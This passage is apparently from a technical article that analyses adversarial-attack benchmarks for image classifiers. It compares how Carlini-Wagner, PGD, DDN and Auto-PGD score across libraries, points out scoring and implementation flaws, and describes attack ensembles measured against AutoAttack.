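| PGD, ART | 96.1% | 63.9% | 86.6% | 72.3% | 93.3% | 82.4% |
| PGD, Foolbox | 93.6% | 60.6% | 87.3% | 70.6% | 86.4% | 79.7% |
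| PGD, DeepRobust | 51.4% | 62.7% | 45.2% | 66.6% | 67.6% | 58.7% |
| PGD, AdvLib | 78.5% | 19.5% | 75.9% | 70.1% | 29.4% | 54.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner, AdvLib | 96.0% | 58.2% | 81.3% | 79.0% | 94.4% | 81.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner, Foolbox | 95.8% | 58.3% | 77.0% | 67.3% | 94.4% | 78.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner, CleverHans | 95.5% | 44.0% | 95.2% | 61.2% | 95.5% | 78.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner, ART | 84.8% | 46.6% | 88.6% | 58.0% | 68.8% | 69.4% |
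| Carlini–Wagner, Torchattacks | 65.3% | 60.3% | 44.8% | 69.3% | 84.4% | 64.8% |

The best version of Carlini–Wagner averages 81.8% and the best version of PGD averages 83.0%. This 1.2-point gap means little because the same attack varies by 17 points or more between libraries.

The comparison looks worse for Carlini–Wagner if BIM counts as a projected gradient attack. Foolbox's BIM, which is PGD without the random start, beat Foolbox's PGD on all five networks. A random start may waste steps when an attack has only 100 at each radius, though the two attacks may also have different default step sizes. Foolbox's BIM also scored higher than AdvLib's Carlini–Wagner on every network, but by less than 1.5 points on the undefended and adversarially trained ones.

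Carlini–Wagner did relatively well on the masked network. AdvLib's version scored 79.0%, while ALMA scored 37.6%, AdvLib's FAB 1.2% and Foolbox's DeepFool 0.9%. FAB and DeepFool rely on linear approximations, which are unreliable on a discontinuous network. Both succeeded on almost every image, but with perturbations far larger than necessary.

Speed at equal cost doesn't separate Carlini–Wagner from DDN. On the undefended network, AdvLib's Carlini–Wagner took 261.5 seconds and Foolbox's DDN took 262.3.

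### Some scores for failed attacks are too high

By definition, an attack that never succeeds has an optimality of zero. In the published tables, Torchattacks' version of Auto-PGD for ℓ2 made one forward pass per image and no backward passes, so it could only have "succeeded" on images the network already misclassified. Yet its optimality scores range from 56.1% to 70.9% and average 63.0%, nearly as high as the 64.8% for the same library's Carlini–Wagner attack.

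A likely cause is that the scoring code draws a straight line between recorded points on the robustness curve. With no successes, the line would run from clean accuracy at radius zero down to zero accuracy at ε₀, the end of the scored range. The attack would then be credited with half the area, which always gives a score of at least 50%. Every score for this run is above 50%, which is consistent with this explanation.

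The leading attacks succeed on nearly every image, so the problem barely affects them, but several versions of Carlini–Wagner failed often. The next table gives the share of correctly classified images on which each version found no adversarial example at any distance. These shares are calculated from the published success rates, which also count images the network misclassifies before any attack. The certified network misclassifies 61% of unmodified images, and the masked network misclassifies 34.5%.

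| Library | Certified | Masked | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 31% | 8% | 0.1% |
| Foolbox | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| CleverHans | 61% | 61% | 1% |
| ART | 73% | 96% | 42% |
| Torchattacks | 69% | 74% | 29% |

ART's version missed 96% of the images it could have broken on the masked network and still scored 58.0%. Foolbox's average of 78.6% is the most trustworthy of the five because its version almost never failed. Foolbox's PGD also almost never failed and averaged 79.7%, so the two attacks still score about the same.

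### The same attack in different libraries

On the undefended network, every version of Carlini–Wagner succeeded on at least 99.5% of images, but their scores range from 65.3% for Torchattacks to 96.0% for AdvLib.

In its source code, the Torchattacks version of the attack uses c = 1 for every image instead of searching over c, which explains much of the difference. By the 2r²/m threshold for the margin loss, an image at distance 1 with a lead of 1.5 logits needs c to be about 1.33, so the attack would fail on it. Robust networks have more images like this, which fits the failure rates above.

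The code also stops early if the batch's total loss has risen since the last check, and it checks ten times during the run. With 1,000 steps, the checks are 100 steps apart, and stopping at the third would give exactly the 201 forward passes that AttackBench recorded on the undefended network. AttackBench attacked 128 CIFAR-10 images at a time, so a rise in the total loss ended the search for all of them, including any whose perturbations were still shrinking.

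This version also defaults to only 50 steps, far fewer than AttackBench allowed. The code doesn't shrink the pixel range before the tanh substitution, so the attack can never change a pixel that starts at exactly 0 or 1, which includes most pixels in an MNIST image.

ART's Carlini–Wagner attack has a different weakness, its extra backward passes, which left it fewer than half as many steps as AdvLib's.

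Other attacks vary even more between libraries. The table gives averages for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, again calculated from the per-network scores.

| Attack | Best version | Weakest version |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD | Original code, 92.9% | ART, 71.5% |
| FMN | AdvLib, 90.8% | Foolbox, 53.9% |
| BIM | Foolbox, 88.3% | ART, 22.5% |
| PGD | Torchattacks, 83.0% | AdvLib, 54.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner | AdvLib, 81.8% | Torchattacks, 64.8% |

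The table leaves out the Auto-PGD run that never attacked. The true gaps may be wider, since some of the weak scores also look inflated. On two networks, for example, Foolbox's FMN has exactly the same scores as that Auto-PGD run.

A library that is good for one norm may be poor for another. AdvLib's PGD is the weakest version for ℓ2, but for ℓ∞ it averages 93.2% and ranks among the five best attacks.

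For ℓ1, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in its original code and 25.6% in ART, the version that uses its queries for five random starts. Cinà and colleagues attribute the 90.9% to AdvLib, but the per-network scores show that it belongs to the original code and that AdvLib's version averages about 81%.

On ImageNet, the ranking of these two versions reversed. AdvLib's Auto-PGD scored 95.9% for ℓ2 and 97.0% for ℓ∞, while the original code scored 36.2% and 39.1%. Their different default losses may partly explain this, but the original code ranked higher on CIFAR-10 despite the same difference.

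Even DDN's score depends on a setting. AdvLib's ordinary version averages 88.5%, while a second version labelled "NQ", presumably for "no quantisation", averages 92.9%. On the calibrated network, the ordinary version scores 82.4% and the NQ version 98.0%. If "NQ" does mean "no quantisation", rounding images to 256 levels lowers DDN's average by more than four points, and a comparison that rounds the output of only one attack would be unfair.

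### The weak ℓ∞ results

Only AdvLib and ART have a Carlini–Wagner attack for ℓ∞ in the benchmark, and both average about 30 points less than AdvLib's PGD.

| Attack and library | Undefended | Certified | Calibrated | Masked | Adversarially trained | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, AdvLib | 96.9% | 94.2% | 97.3% | 81.9% | 95.9% | 93.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner, AdvLib | 61.0% | 77.0% | 0.6% | 81.4% | 94.9% | 63.0% |
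| Carlini–Wagner, ART | 42.3% | 69.2% | 61.7% | 57.9% | 81.1% | 62.4% |

On the calibrated network, AdvLib's attack succeeded on every image but scored only 0.6%, because nearly all its perturbations were longer than ε₀ and so didn't count. This defence is very weak against ℓ∞ attacks. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, AutoAttack reduced a network trained with the same method to 0% accuracy at a radius of 8/255, or about 0.03, so ε₀ is probably small.

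The original ℓ∞ attack has to lower its threshold τ 33 times to get below 8/255. If AdvLib's version follows a similar schedule, it probably stopped too soon, since it used only 613 of its 2,000 queries.

ART's attack probably did not do much better on the same network, despite its score of 61.7%. That score matches the ℓ∞ score of the Auto-PGD run that made no backward passes. Since ART's attack succeeded on 99.7% of images, its perturbations were most likely all beyond ε₀ too, and the scoring problem hid this.

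AdvLib's version is clearly better than ART's, although their overall averages are almost equal. Without the calibrated network, AdvLib's averages 78.6% and ART's 62.6%. AdvLib's came within a point of PGD on the masked and adversarially trained networks but was far behind on the undefended one.

### How much truncation and default settings explain

Carlini–Wagner's ℓ2 rank may have suffered because Cinà and colleagues shortened its search over c and otherwise used each library's default settings.

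DDN's lead over AdvLib's Carlini–Wagner attack comes mostly from the certified network, where it is 31 points, and the calibrated network, where it is 17. The lead is 4 points on the masked network and about 2 on the undefended and adversarially trained ones. Truncation can't have weakened the Carlini–Wagner attack much on those last two, because it had little room to improve there.

Default settings explain most of the gap on the calibrated network. CleverHans's version scored 95.2% there and AdvLib's scored 81.3%, with almost the same number of queries. Choosing the best library for each network in hindsight would raise Carlini–Wagner's average to 84.8%, leaving out Torchattacks' inflated score on the certified network, and would raise PGD's to 85.5%. DDN would still lead by about 8 points, and three quarters of that lead would come from the certified network.

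On the certified network, truncation could plausibly explain AdvLib's failures, since a search that runs out of queries may never reach a large enough c. It is a less convincing explanation for the low scores as a whole, because Foolbox's version succeeded on nearly every image and scored no higher, so its perturbations must have been too long. PGD also did badly on this network, with no score above 69%. The network is also an unusual test case because it misclassifies most images before any attack begins.

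In the ALMA paper, longer runs helped Carlini–Wagner on an MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ attacks but not on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. More queries would therefore probably help on some robust networks and make little difference on ordinary ones.

A direct test of truncation would run the best versions of Carlini–Wagner at 2,000, 20,000 and 180,000 queries on the same images. Until someone does this, Carlini–Wagner seems a mediocre choice for ℓ2 at 2,000 queries, mainly because it is unreliable on unusual networks. On the strong adversarially trained network, its best versions came within about a point of DDN.

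### Building an ensemble from several attacks

*Adversarial Frontiers*, from July 2026, compares combinations of attacks. Its pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks: PDPGD, PDGD, FMN, APGDmin, ALMA, DDN and σ-zero. Each can use up to 1,000 queries per run. The pool also includes runs aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes, and five random restarts for every attack except ALMA and DDN.

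A greedy procedure allocates a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image among attacks. It starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the block of queries that raises average optimality most per query. The larger ensembles extend the smaller ones, so an evaluator can start with 4,000 queries and continue later without repeating work.

The researchers built the ensembles on 17 networks and tested them on 13 others, using 1,000 images for each network and norm. Average optimality differed by less than 0.4 points between the two groups, so the procedure had not overfitted to the first 17.

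The table adds up the queries that each attack received in the ℓ2 ensembles.

| Attack | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDGD | 1,400 | 4,300 | 6,100 |
| ALMA | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| APGDmin | 1,600 | 2,700 | 2,900 |
| DDN, FMN and PDPGD | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two penalty-based attacks, PDGD and ALMA, together account for 60% of the queries in the smallest ensemble and 76% in the largest. The weighted sum that Szegedy and colleagues introduced in 2013 is therefore still useful, though the original method of searching for the weight takes a lot of computation.

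DDN gets no share of the ensemble even though it leads AttackBench for ℓ2, where ALMA averaged only 76.0%. An ensemble needs attacks that do well where the others do badly. ALMA scored over 98% on the undefended and adversarially trained networks, and its low average came mainly from the masked and calibrated ones. It can still be useful in an ensemble if another attack does well on those.

For the other norms, σ-zero receives most of the ℓ0 queries, and APGDmin receives most of them for ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

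### How the ensembles compare with AutoAttack

The table compares the ensembles with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out networks. AutoAttack's averages are calculated from its scores on individual networks. The last two columns count the networks on which the 12,000-query ensemble was at least as strong.

| Norm | AutoAttack optimality | 4,000-query ensemble | 12,000-query ensemble | At least as strong by optimality | At least as strong at the standard radius |
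|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The optimality columns favour the ensembles because the frontier comes from the same pool of attacks, and the procedure chose the ensembles to approach it. AutoAttack also gives only one point on the robustness curve per run, so the researchers ran it at ten radii and joined the points with straight lines. Where the true curve falls below these lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is.

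Accuracy at the standard radius is a cleaner comparison, though it gives AutoAttack an advantage because AutoAttack searches only at that radius. For ℓ2, the 12,000-query ensemble still lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack. For ℓ∞, AutoAttack was better by an average of 0.2 points.

The largest ℓ2 improvement was on I3, an ImageNet network trained against ℓ∞ attacks. At an ℓ2 radius of 3, AutoAttack left it with 20.3% accuracy on 1,000 images. The ensembles reduced this to 16.8% with 4,000 queries, 15.7% with 8,000 and 15.5% with 12,000. The largest ensemble therefore found adversarial examples for nearly a quarter of the images that had survived AutoAttack. For ℓ∞ on the same network, the ensembles did not improve on AutoAttack, leaving 54.1% accuracy compared with AutoAttack's 53.9%.

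AutoAttack used an average of 2,204 queries per image on I3, about half as many as the smallest ensemble, so this comparison was unequal. The CIFAR-10 networks provide a better test. On seven of the eight held-out networks, AutoAttack used between 5,872 and 7,006 queries for ℓ2. The 4,000-query ensemble reduced accuracy further on all seven, but by only 0.5 points on average. The ensembles therefore keep an advantage when they use no more queries than AutoAttack, but it is much smaller than the I3 result suggests.

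### Rankings that depend on the radius

The ensembles measure a distance for every image, so they also show how the choice of radius affects the ranking of defences. When the researchers ranked the 20 CIFAR-10 networks by AutoAttack accuracy at different ℓ2 radii, 17 of them moved by at least five places. At the standard radius of 0.5, one network had 71.1% accuracy and another 58.9%, but their accuracy curves crossed at a larger radius, and the second network had a slightly larger area under its whole curve.

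*Adversarial Frontiers* ranks defences without choosing a radius. It takes the largest distance that any network achieved for each image and builds a "defence frontier" from these distances. A network's score is the area under its curve divided by the area under the frontier. The network with 58.9% accuracy scores 60.4%, slightly higher than the 59.5% scored by the network with 71.1% accuracy. Like attack optimality, the score depends on what else is in the pool.

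The paper also suggests a way to save queries. An evaluator can reject a new defence if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below an older defence's curve after 12,000, since more queries can only lower the new defence's curve. This shows which defence would do better under the 12,000-query ensemble, but it doesn't prove that the new defence is less robust, because a stronger attack might lower the older defence's curve even further.

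The pool contains only white-box gradient attacks, so the researchers warn that it can't fairly evaluate defences that mask gradients. It also leaves out Carlini–Wagner and L-BFGS, so the results don't show whether either would improve the ensembles. Carlini–Wagner might improve them, as it did in Marro and Lombardi's pool on CIFAR-10.

Testing this would require running only the attack being added to the pool, not repeating the others. *AttackBenchLib*, by Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues, presents a newer software version of AttackBench that can run Carlini–Wagner for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ through other libraries. Its list of attacks doesn't include L-BFGS, so anyone who wants to compare the 2013 attack at equal cost has to add it themselves.
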